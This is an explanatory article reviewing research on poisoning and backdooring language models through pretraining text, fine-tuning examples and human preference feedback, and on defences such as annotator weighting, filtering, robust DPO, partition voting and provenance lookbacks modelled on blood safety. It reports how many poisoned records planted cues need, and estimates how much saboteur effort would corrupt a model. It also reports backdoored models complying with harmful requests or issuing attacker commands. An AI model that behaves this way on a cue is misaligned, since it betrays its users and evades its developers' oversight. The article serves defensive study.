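The evidence for a fixed number of bad examples comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. With 250 bad documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a cue appeared, while 100 documents did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's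 training text and more than 20 times that share of the smallest model's.

In a separate test, bad examples taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. Their share of the training data varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended on how many the model had seen, whatever their share. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switching behavior, at a rate that varied with how the bad examples had been spread through the data.

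Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. An attack needed about as many bad examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. The models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned to comply with harmful requests when the cue was present.

In that test, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests. The researchers always matched the number of clean examples of refusing harmful requests to the number of bad examples of complying with them. So although the bad share of the whole dataset fell sharply, bad examples still made up half of the examples involving harmful requests. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of adding many more clean refusals.

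None of these experiments tested a fixed number of bad records in preference comparisons. Souly and colleagues note that no earlier study of later-stage training, including several on comparisons, had varied the mix of clean and bad data to test this. The existing results on feedback are only suggestive, and they conflict.

Rando and Tramèr trained a chatbot for two passes over a set of prompts, 3% of which were bad. The backdoor appeared, but it was weaker than after one pass with 5% bad prompts, even though the chatbot had seen more bad prompts in total, counting repeats. They take this to mean that the share of bad prompts matters more than the number. The result is some evidence for that, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two, because a model may learn less from a repeated prompt than from a new one.

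Baumgärtner and colleagues' results on two datasets leave unclear whether the number of bad records or their share of the data matters more. In the Reddit data, 3,500 bad records (a 1% share) raised the rate at which the reward model favoured the attacker's answers from 65% to 90%. In Anthropic's data, 2,000 bad records (a 4.6% share) raised it from 22% to 88%. The similar final rates seem to suggest that the number matters more, but the smaller number of records at the higher share caused the much bigger change.

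Researchers could test this directly by adding the same 250 bad comparisons to datasets of 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million honest ones, then training one chatbot on each dataset with full RLHF and another with DPO. They would also need to vary how many of the honest comparisons concern the same kind of request as the bad ones.

### Faults that outlast later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether good feedback removes faults a model picked up earlier. They used models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models first trained on 100 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), 0.1% of which was bad. Three stages of clean training followed: imitating example answers, DPO on comparisons about safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The finished models worked as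 agents that issue commands to a computer.

On 92.7% of prompts that contained a cue, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure favours the attacker, since one success in 32 is enough, but clean models never issued the command at all. DPO on the clean comparisons barely reduced the fault, with the rate falling from 92.0% to 91.3%. Larger models were more vulnerable. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

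A different cue worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Hu and colleagues also tested that cue at lower doses. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. At 0.01%, 20 times that dose, it did so on 0.8%. The researchers trained only one model at each of these doses and attribute the reversal to chance. Still, 2,500 documents had little effect here, while 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues, who studied a simpler fault and measured it before any safety training. The number of records an attacker needs evidently depends on what the model has to learn and how much training follows.

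The feedback in Hu and colleagues' experiment was clean throughout, so this result hasn't been shown for bad feedback either. Feedback enters training late, so fewer stages remain that could remove a fault it introduces. But a model usually sees far less feedback than pretraining text, so faults learned from feedback might be easier to remove. An experiment that reversed the design, with clean text and bad comparisons followed by further clean training, would show which consideration matters more.

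### Harm without malice

Careless annotators do less damage than saboteurs because random choices shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it, as in the example of the two letters. If a fraction c of annotators choose at random, a developer needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many comparisons to measure the lead equally well. That is 56% more if one annotator in five chooses at random, and four times as many if half do. Random choices cost money and weaken what the model learns, but they don't teach it anything harmful.

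Real preference data is already noisy. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, trained only on clean data, disagreed with the human annotators on 27% of test pairs, which they describe as a very strong result for that dataset. Some of that disagreement must be the reward model's own error, but much of it probably comes from annotators disagreeing with one another. Training with that reward model still made chatbots considerably less harmful.

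Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much corruption it takes to make a model harmful in general, without any cue. Corrupting a carefully chosen 25% of the comparisons, more than 10,000 records, did about as much harm as corrupting a random 50%. Reversing a random half of the choices leaves no information about which answers are safer, since either answer is then equally likely to be marked as better. An informed attacker who corrupts a quarter of the records can thus do about as much harm as if every annotator had clicked at random.

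Methods that tolerate random errors don't necessarily resist deliberate ones. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels. When the cue was present, bad comparisons lowered the quality of its answers by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. The drop was smaller, at 22.7 points, for another variant designed to reduce overfitting (learning the training examples too closely).

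Machine-written feedback can do harm even when its content looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of that model on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the sequences didn't mention animals. Harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in the same way.

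The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins. A model's output seems to carry faint statistical traces of its internal settings. When a near-identical model learns to reproduce that output, its own settings shift in the same direction, but the traces don't have this effect on a model built differently.

This matters most when annotators write text for a model to imitate. An OpenAI contractor who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT may be supplying text by a close relative of the model in training, which is when traits can pass between models. Text from a rival company's chatbot should carry much less risk. The risk is also lower when an annotator copies a chatbot's verdict on two answers, because that records only a single choice, and the owl experiments used written output. Developers also deliberately train on text by related models, so the main added danger of pasted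 text is that they don't know which model wrote it or what instructions it had.

### The work of one annotator

The table converts the amounts of bad feedback above into working time, assuming that each comparison takes five minutes. It covers Rando and Tramèr's dataset and a dataset of one million comparisons. The last row also assumes that the same number of bad records is enough for a dataset of any size, which nobody has demonstrated for comparisons.

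| Dose | 42,500 comparisons | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (damaged the reward model) | 18 hours | 417 hours |
| 5% (damaged the chatbot) | 177 hours | 4,167 hours |
| 250 records at any size | 21 hours | 21 hours |

With the smaller dataset, one person could damage the reward model in half a week and the chatbot in about a month. With the larger one, making 5% of the feedback bad would take one person two years of full-time work. If a fixed number of bad examples were enough regardless of dataset size, one person could produce them in three days.

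The number of saboteurs needed to reach the 5% dose depends on the size of the workforce. According to Lambert, a delivery usually takes six weeks. About 15 full-time annotators could produce 42,500 comparisons in that time, each supplying nearly 7% of the data, so one saboteur could exceed the dose alone. If ten thousand contractors did equal amounts of work, it would take 500 saboteurs to reach it.

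These figures are for attackers who know a good deal about the training. Rando and Tramèr's attacker benefits if the developer reuses prompts, and the informed attacker against DPO needs a model trained on the clean data. Many annotators don't know which company will use their work. Guessing the wrong model would make the attack much weaker, because the most influential records for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with those for the other two models that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested.

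The models were also small by current standards, with none above 32 billion parameters in the experiments on comparisons. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiment and about equally vulnerable in Rando and Tramèr's. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, they were sometimes more vulnerable and sometimes about equally vulnerable. These doses are only a guess for a leading commercial chatbot, which could take more or less bad feedback to change.

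Rando and Tramèr state openly that they assume nobody reviews the annotators, the assumption that favors the attacker most. In the dataset they used, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers, so a saboteur needed no accomplice. If 5% of annotators were saboteurs and three people chosen at random judged each pair, honest annotators would hold the majority on more than 99% of pairs, by the same arithmetic as for independent mistakes. A saboteur would also have to avoid attention. One who corrupted only every tenth comparison would need about 1,770 hours, most of a working year, to supply the 2,130 bad records that damaged the chatbot.

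## Cleaning pooled feedback when the source is unknown

Manufacturers could make plasma products safer by heating them, without finding out which donors were infected. Some researchers hope to treat pooled feedback the same way, processing all of it so that the bad records in it do little harm. Unlike gold questions and peer prediction, which check annotators while they work, the methods in this section start from data a developer already has, often with little information about who produced it.

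Heating worked because viruses break down under conditions that factor VIII can survive with the right protection. No similar treatment can remove bad comparisons, because each consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice, just like a good one. A developer therefore has to infer from other records which choices are wrong, or limit the influence of all records, good and bad.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

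A developer can have several people judge each pair and take the majority's choice, but three judgements per pair cost three times as much as one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for extracting more information from those judgements. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) describes it as inferring each annotator's error rate by maximum likelihood, which means finding the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

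Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the same few hundred pairs, and nobody knows the right answers. Ana agrees with Ben on 68% of pairs and with Chloe on 68%, while Ben and Chloe agree with each other on 58%. If all three do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, only one set of accuracies fits: 95% for Ana and 70% for each of the others. (Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ana and Ben should agree on 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 68%.)

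Each vote then gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. Ana's weight is 2.9 and the other two have 0.85 each, so her vote decides the result even when they both disagree with her. She is right in 78% of those cases. The weighted vote is right on 95% of pairs, compared with 89% for a simple majority.

The developer needs to know which records came from the same person. A pseudonymous identifier such as "annotator 417" is enough, but many datasets don't include one.

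Weighting works well against low-effort work, because someone who guesses agrees with everyone about half the time and gets a weight near zero. It also reduces the influence of people who make many independent mistakes. Machine-written feedback can defeat it. If Ben and Chloe both copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, they agree on every pair, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 68%. A saboteur who judges honestly except when a cue appears also keeps a high weight.

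*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot training and estimates each annotator's systematic biases as well as their accuracy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) needs no annotator identifiers because it weights each comparison instead of each annotator. A weight of 1 means the label matches the true preference, 0 means it is the opposite, and 0.5 means it carries no information. Because each comparison has its own weight, training could treat any surprising label as an error, so the method adds a penalty that limits lower weights to the minority of comparisons that fit badly.

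This works only if most comparisons are reliable. In the earlier example with 500 bad records and 20 honest ones, the honest records would be the ones that fit badly.

### Removing suspicious records

Bad training examples often stand out inside image-recognition models. In the study where they made models harmful with 0.5% bad data, Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested whether this is true of preference comparisons. They trained models on data in which 5% of the comparisons were bad, then tried several established filters.

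One filter looks for records that a model represents in an unusual way. This did not separate the bad comparisons from the good ones, even though the backdoor worked. Another filter groups records by the direction in which each one changes the model during training. The bad comparisons were spread across the groups, and the few groups that were mostly bad held only one to five records each.

Removing the 10% of records that the model fitted worst also missed most of the bad ones. Removing those it fitted best caught about 60% of the comparisons that an informed attacker had chosen by one method, but few of those chosen at random or by another method. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether to remove the best-fitted or the worst-fitted records.

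Even the filter that caught 60% of bad comparisons would leave about 850 of the 2,100 in the data. If it removed 10% of the data overall, those 850 would make up 2.2% of what was left, more than four times the share that had made a model harmful. The developer would also lose about 3,000 good comparisons.

A newer method filters comparisons by what they reward. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The researchers looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant these were to safety, and kept 32 out of 16,384. They used those 32 to score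 each comparison by how much safer the preferred answer appeared than the rejected one.

Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised a small reward model's result on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, and a larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Dropping a random 4% changed the results by up to 0.7 points, so the improvement is probably real but modest. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% helped less, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare borderline cases that the model needs.

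The filter requires no new human judgements, but the developer has to train a reward model and an autoencoder, then retrain the reward model on the remaining data. It should be able to catch mistakes and sabotage that reward unsafe answers, whether or not the prompt contains a cue. Shi and colleagues didn't test this by planting bad records and checking whether the filter removed them. A filter built around safety would presumably miss a saboteur who promotes a company, or an annotator who clicks at random between two harmless answers.

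### Training that allows for wrong labels

A developer can also keep every record and change the training formula. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the choice the annotator recorded. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random, DPO moves each learned preference towards 50% by 2ε of the distance. Reversing 10% of labels therefore does the same damage as having one annotator in five choose by coin flip.

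Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with a different loss:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true preference is for letter A, and the model gives A a 73% chance. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for one that favours B. If ε is 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of the labels favour A and 20% favour B, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

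The correction removes the distortion on average, but it makes training noisier. A developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data to compensate, which is 25 times as much when 40% of labels are wrong.

In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of its 10,000 comparisons at random. The average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected version, the same as with clean data. The error rate in Anthropic's real comparisons was unknown, so they tried four values and got the best results by assuming 10%. The corrected version's advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller on this data.

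A loss that assumes the same rate of reversed labels everywhere suits low-effort work and scattered mistakes. People presumably make more mistakes on close comparisons than on easy ones, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a reversed label varies with the comparison. Neither loss is designed for poisoned feedback. An attacker can reverse every label in one narrow situation, and a loss that assumes a 10% error rate everywhere will treat most of those labels as correct.

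*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against deliberately reversed labels. In the simplified models studied, a developer can calculate before training how much damage reversing any label could do, based on how different the two answers are. The developer then drops, or gives less weight to, the K comparisons with the greatest potential for damage, without trying to identify which labels were reversed. The mathematical guarantee holds only if K is at least as large as the number of reversed labels.

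They tested this by reversing 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, which they describe as a severe stress test. When they reversed the comparisons with the greatest potential for damage, dropping those comparisons cut the trained model's distance from a cleanly trained one by almost 90%. Against an attack aimed at producing a particular behaviour, the defence did only 9% better than a standard penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The defence also discarded 30% of the data, including good records. Yang and colleagues found that when fewer labels are wrong, losing good data can do more harm than the attack.

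### Training separate models and taking a vote

Dividing the data gives the strongest guarantees. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into separate portions, trained one image classifier on each, and took the most common answer. Each record belongs to only one portion, so k bad records can change at most k votes.

Suppose a developer trains 20 chatbots this way, and 15 vote to refuse a request while five vote to answer it. Each bad record can change at most one vote, so four bad records would leave refusal ahead by at least 11 to 9, no matter how the attacker chose them, and a tie would require at least five.

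The guarantee holds only if each record's portion depends on that record alone. Otherwise, adding one record could move others into different portions. An altered record can affect two portions, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Levine and Feizi ignore the label when they assign records to portions, so reversing a label affects only one portion.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the idea to chatbots. They divided Anthropic's comparisons into 20 portions and trained models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, which voted on each token. With 20 voters, no guarantee can cover more than nine bad records, because ten could tie even a unanimous vote. For one of the models, a simple vote guaranteed the first token against one bad record on 86% of prompts, but against nine on only about 10%. In experiments by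 Pathmanathan and colleagues, an informed attacker made a DPO-trained model harmful with about 212 bad comparisons, far more than a guarantee against nine would cover.

Splitting the data into more portions can guarantee protection against more bad examples. In a test that used example answers instead of comparisons, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models, each on only 100 examples, to choose software tools. For the typical prompt, an attacker would have needed at least 249 bad examples to change the chosen tool. But running all 500 models on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

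Voting gave more protection in practice than was guaranteed. With 10% of the comparisons bad, an attack like the one in POISONBENCH succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against any of the 20-model groups. A vote suppresses behaviour that only a minority of the models show. But each model in a group had also seen about a twentieth as many bad records as the single model, though they made up about the same share of its data, so it's unclear from the experiment whether the voting or the smaller number of bad records mattered more.

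Voting can't remove a fault present in every portion of the data. If annotators generally prefer flattery, or many of them copy the same chatbot, all 20 models will learn the same fault and agree.

A developer with pseudonymous annotator identifiers could improve this design by keeping each annotator's records together in one portion. Then k dishonest annotators could change at most k votes, no matter how many records each submitted. The design would fail if one person could work under several identities.

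### Limiting what one annotator can gain

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators may become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Standard RLHF combines answers much like a Borda count, a voting rule that favours options that beat many others. An annotator who wants answer A to win can then help it by ranking its strongest rival last, even below answers they like less.

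Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that takes the median of annotators' preferences. They prove that the most an annotator can gain by lying under this rule shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the maximum gain. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the full range of ways the model might behave.

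The method leaves a small incentive to lie because removing it completely would require a rule that can serve most people badly. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, under which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

Using the median can also reduce quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues' upper bound on this loss includes a term proportional to k√(1/n), where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The bound describes the worst case, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

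The median protects against a saboteur or lobbyist who exaggerates, and a few careless annotators barely move it. It doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Like reliability weighting, it requires the developer to know which comparisons came from the same person.

### Honest minorities

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they can give too little weight to honest people with unusual views. Suppose a careful annotator is normally right 95% of the time but belongs to a group that finds certain jokes offensive when most people don't. If those jokes make up a fifth of the pairs, the annotator's estimated accuracy falls to about 77% and their weight from 2.9 to 1.2. They lose influence on every subject, including those where they agree with everyone else.

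The corrected loss has a similar effect. If 70% of people honestly prefer letter A and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are wrong, the model learns an 83% preference for A, because the correction treats some of the minority's honest labels as errors.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests separating annotators who contradict themselves from those who consistently disagree with others. A developer can ask the same annotator a question again later, reword it, or swap the order of the answers. If the choice changes, the annotator probably had no settled view. If it stays the same, the disagreement may be worth keeping. Repeating questions costs money, but this test is fairer to people in the minority than discarding answers that differ from the majority's.

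Consistency helps to identify low-effort work, but a saboteur can also be consistent, and so can an annotator who always asks the same chatbot. A developer therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether an annotator who regularly disagrees with the others is honest. It seems safer to have someone read unusual records before deleting them, at least on subjects where people reasonably differ.

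### Replacing people with AI feedback

A developer could avoid dishonest annotators by having a model judge the answers, as many already do. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as "noisy, often based on LLM judges". A model earns nothing by rushing and doesn't get bored, so much of the argument about payment doesn't apply to it.

But the errors now come from one source. If one annotator in 10,000 believes that a false statute is real, the others can outvote them, but if one model judges every comparison and believes it, there are no other votes to correct the mistake. The model will often repeat the mistake when asked again, and if the data is divided into portions, the mistake will appear in all of them. Using several models helps only partly, since Kohli's nine were worth only about two independent votes. A model may also have learned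 its faults from an earlier pool of human feedback, in which case using it as a judge carries that pool's contamination into the new data.

Even when a model labels the data, people are usually involved somewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using human preference labels to guide a model that labels further data. If 10,000 human judgements guide the labelling of a million comparisons, each judgement influences about 100 comparisons on average, so a bad one could do more damage than it would in an ordinary pool. But a developer can check 10,000 judgements much more carefully than a million.

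A single AI judge is also easier to examine and correct than thousands of people. A developer can test the judge on any number of known cases before using it. If a fault turns up later, the developer can fix the judge and have it relabel every comparison, which would be far too expensive with human annotators. But someone has to notice the fault first, and labels that all come from the same judge won't reveal it by contradicting one another.

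## Tracing feedback to its source and recalling it

Several methods of cleaning pooled feedback work only if the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person. A provenance record shows who produced a piece of data, when, and under what conditions. With such records, a developer who discovers a bad annotator in June can find and withdraw everything that person has submitted since January. Blood services have decades of experience with finding and withdrawing donations, but have found it much harder to undo harm already done. AI developers have the same difficulty with models they have already trained.

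### The label on the bag

A label is the simplest provenance record. Since 1978 American regulators have required every container of blood for transfusion to carry the words "paid donor" or "volunteer donor", as prominently as the name of the product. The rule allows payment and defines a paid donor as someone who receives "monetary payment", which includes anything the donor can readily turn into cash.

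FDA's *Compliance Policy Guide CPG Sec. 230.150* (2019) shows how flexible that definition is. A blood donor who receives a raffle ticket is still a volunteer, whatever the prize is worth, but one who receives a television is generally a paid donor because televisions are easy to sell. Tickets to a professional sports match usually count as payment, while cinema tickets usually don't. If rewards grow with each visit, the same person can be a volunteer when they receive a T-shirt and a paid donor when they receive a television on the tenth visit.

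The definition depends on the form of the reward, not on whether the donor has a reason to lie. A blood bank that gives $5 to everyone who turns up, including people it rejects, must label the blood as paid, although a donor with hepatitis gains nothing by hiding the infection. A blood bank that raffles a car among the donors it accepts can call them volunteers, although the raffle gives them a reason to lie.

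Thompson (2020), in *A Penny for Your Clots?*, argues that the labelling rule had wide effects because no hospital wanted blood whose label suggested it was inferior. One blood bank director said that anyone who labelled blood as paid "might as well pour it down the drain", but that was in a 1972 article, before the rule existed. By Thompson's own figures, paid donors' share of whole blood had also fallen before the rule, from 25% to 3% in the five years to 1976. Blood banks had set themselves the goal of eliminating paid donors by 1975, and federal policy encouraged them. The label therefore probably did more to keep paid blood from returning than to drive it out.

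The labeling rule exempts plasma that manufacturers turn into medicines, and companies still pay most of the people who supply it. They might have kept paying even if the plasma had to be labeled, because manufacturers also treat it to destroy viruses, which gives buyers less reason to care who supplied it.

Developers would learn more from the terms of payment for feedback than from a "paid" label, which would add very little information because they pay most of their annotators. For example, paying the Planet Hunters workers per box led them to draw too many boxes.

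### Finding earlier donations

Blood services often learn that a donor is unsafe only after using the blood. A recently infected person can pass a test during the "window" period, before the test can detect the infection. If that person tests positive at a later visit, the blood service has to find out what happened to the earlier donations. This search, and the withdrawal that follows, is called a lookback.

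The United States introduced a lookback rule for HIV in September 1996, according to ISPE's *Preambles to 21 CFR Part 606*, a list of rule changes kept by a society of pharmaceutical engineers. The current text, reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, gives a blood bank three calendar days after a positive test to search its records. It must quarantine any usable donations from the 12 months before the donor's last negative test, and tell hospitals to do the same. The period can be shorter if a test has detected the virus itself. The blood bank then runs a more specific test and has 45 days to report the result. If that test confirms the infection, hospitals must try to warn the patients who received the blood, or their doctors, within 12 weeks.

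If a blood donor tests positive in June 2026 after a clean test in March 2026, the search goes back to March 2025, a year before the clean test. The last clean test does not clear earlier donations. Similarly, an annotator's last passed check should not clear their earlier feedback, especially if a chatbot could have passed that check.

Lookback for hepatitis C took longer. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* made it compulsory in 2007. According to that document, the agency's advisers discussed the idea in 1993. They unanimously supported quarantining earlier donations but only marginally supported notifying hospitals so that patients could be told, because nobody had established that this would benefit public health. In 1997, another committee discussed improvements in testing and in treatment, which made finding infected patients more useful, and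 then recommended lookback. The 2007 rule also required blood banks to keep their records for ten years, because hepatitis C can go unnoticed for decades.

A search requires records. In Britain, poor recording of transfusions made it impossible to trace most recipients, according to the Hepatitis C Trust's *The Infected blood inquiry*.

The American rule does not require quarantine of pooled plasma when the manufacturer of the final product uses proven methods to remove or destroy viruses. Nobody can remove one donation from a pool of thousands, so manufacturers must rely on treatment to make the plasma safe. AI developers have no equally reliable treatment, so they have a stronger reason to keep records. They can also correct a dataset more easily, because each comparison remains a separate item that they can delete.

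### One donor, eight centres

Manufacturers of plasma products once argued that their pools were too large to recall. In July 1983 Michael Rodell of Armour told advisers to American regulators that withdrawing every product containing plasma from one donor with AIDS could affect 25 million to 250 million units of factor VIII. The industry made about 800 million units a year, so a recall over a single donor could remove between 3% and 31% of a year's supply. The regulators decided to consider each case separately. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) describes the system as in effect too big to be allowed to fail.

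British officials considered making manufacturers print the date of plasma collection on the label, but never imposed the requirement. American regulators had asked companies in March 1983 to exclude donors at high risk of AIDS, so a date would have helped doctors recognise the older, riskier stock. The Inquiry thinks officials should have required the date if they were going to let the older stock in. It adds that recording the place of collection would have helped companies stop using a source linked to infections.

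In May 1985 Armour traced a donor who had developed AIDS since giving plasma that went into batch Y69402 of its heated factor VIII. The donor had passed every screening test at the time, according to a letter from the British health department (Woodhead, 1985). Between December 1984 and January 1985 the batch had gone to eight centres, in Nottingham, Newcastle, Margate, Southampton, Belfast, Swansea, Lewisham and Sheffield. On 10 May Armour wrote to ask the centres whether they had any left.

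The letter came too late for the patient who had apparently caught HIV from Armour's product in February. The Lewisham centre had supplied his bottles, which came from this batch. In August 1986 Armour heard of another possible infection from the batch, in Swansea. The health department's letter of 13 May 1985 said the company had already contacted all recipients of the batch, but in October Armour was still waiting for written replies from some centres.

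Recalling the batch also didn't fix the larger problem. Armour's heating didn't reliably destroy HIV, and other batches stayed on sale in Britain until October 1986. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it deleted one annotator's bad work but kept the deadlines or weak checks that had allowed it.

A recall can cover a whole type of product without anyone knowing which donor was infected. In October 1985 the main English and Scottish laboratories recalled all their unheated factor IX, a treatment for a rarer form of haemophilia, as they began to supply a heated version. Scotland also recalled its unheated factor VIII in 1985, but England did not. England did not have enough of its own heated factor VIII for everyone, so a recall would have meant using more commercial products. The Infected Blood Inquiry still argues that products known to be more dangerous should have been recalled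 as soon as reasonably possible. It accepts that some regions might have needed to wait for a new financial year to pay for replacements, but sees no good reason for a longer delay.

An AI developer could withdraw every comparison made under faulty instructions or before it introduced an important check. To find them, it would need only the date of each comparison and the version of the instructions used, not the annotators' identities.

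### A record for each comparison

A developer that wanted to run lookbacks would need to attach more to each comparison than the prompt, the answers and the choice.

| Information | Use in a lookback |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous annotator number | Finding everything one person submitted |
| Agency and project | Warning the supplier and its other customers |
| Terms of payment | Checking whether one pay scheme produces worse work |
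| Version of the instructions | Withdrawing work done under faulty rules |
| Date and time taken | Deciding how far back to search |
| Checks passed and failed | Finding the last work known to be genuine |
| Datasets containing the comparison | Withdrawing every copy |
| Models trained on those datasets | Choosing which models to test or retrain |

The records would take up little storage, about half a gigabyte for a million comparisons at 500 bytes each, but keeping them up to date takes work. An agency can fill in most of the information when the annotator submits the comparison, but the lists of datasets and models keep growing for years as developers copy, filter and merge data. Each comparison therefore needs a permanent number that stays with every copy.

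Suppose an agency discovers on 10 June that annotator 417 has been pasting answers into a chatbot and submitting its choices. The annotator has contributed 1,200 comparisons to three datasets since January.

| Dataset | All comparisons | From annotator 417 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% |
| B | 50,000 | 400 | 0.8% |
| C | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The agency tells its customers within three days, and they set aside all 1,200 comparisons without deleting them. The annotator passed a set of gold questions in April, but the chatbot may have answered those. If a supervisor watched the annotator work in February, the customers can probably restore the comparisons from that session, but the rest remain in doubt.

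Next, a trusted annotator judges a random 100 of the comparisons again without seeing the original choices. Suppose trusted annotators normally agree 73% of the time. If the new choices match annotator 417's about as often, the old ones are probably no worse than usual, and a developer could keep them and relabel them as AI feedback. A match rate near 50% would suggest careless clicking. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it would reveal a large drop in quality but not a small one. It could easily miss sabotage confined to one subject, so someone should also check which subjects the disagreements involve.

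If the comparisons turn out to be bad, replacing all 1,200 at five minutes each takes 100 hours of work. Paying for those hours costs little compared with a $500,000 contract.

Deciding what to do with the models is harder. If annotator 417 had been a saboteur, the shares in datasets A and B would both exceed the 0.5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model but fall short of the 5% that corrupted their chatbots. A cautious developer would retrain the reward models built on A and B and test the chatbots trained with them. Dataset C probably needs only 100 new comparisons, unless the bad ones were concentrated on one rare kind of prompt. If the annotator merely copied a competent chatbot, retraining any of the models may waste money.

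### Working back from a fault

Annotator 417 was caught at work, but in other cases a developer may notice a fault in a model without knowing who caused it. Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, estimate how much each training record contributed to a chosen behaviour, without retraining the model once for every record.

The developer first collects a small set of trusted comparisons that show the right behaviour. It then asks how the model's error on that set would change if one training record counted slightly more. For a model with a single adjustable number, the formula is:

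influence = −(v × t) / h

Here v is how fast the error on the trusted set rises as the number increases, t is the same for the error on the training record, and h measures how strongly the rest of the data holds the number in place. Suppose v is 2, t is −0.5 and h is 4. Training on the record raises the number, which makes the model worse on the trusted set, and the influence is 0.25. A positive influence means the record does harm, and a negative one means it helps.

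A language model has millions or billions of such numbers, and h becomes an enormous table of how they interact. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used an approximation and compressed the information about each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

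To test the method, they trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They had reversed 6.6% of the choices in one dataset to favour longer answers, and 4.2% in another to favour flattering ones. Given a randomly chosen reversed comparison and a randomly chosen unaltered one, the method would rank the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time in the length dataset and 71% in the flattery dataset. Guessing would score 50%, and other statistical detectors scored about 60%.

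They also searched the original data for real mistakes. People checked the 100 comparisons that the method, using trusted examples of good short answers, ranked as most harmful, and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. The method therefore finds mislabelled comparisons much faster than random checking, but deleting everything it flagged would also discard many correct ones.

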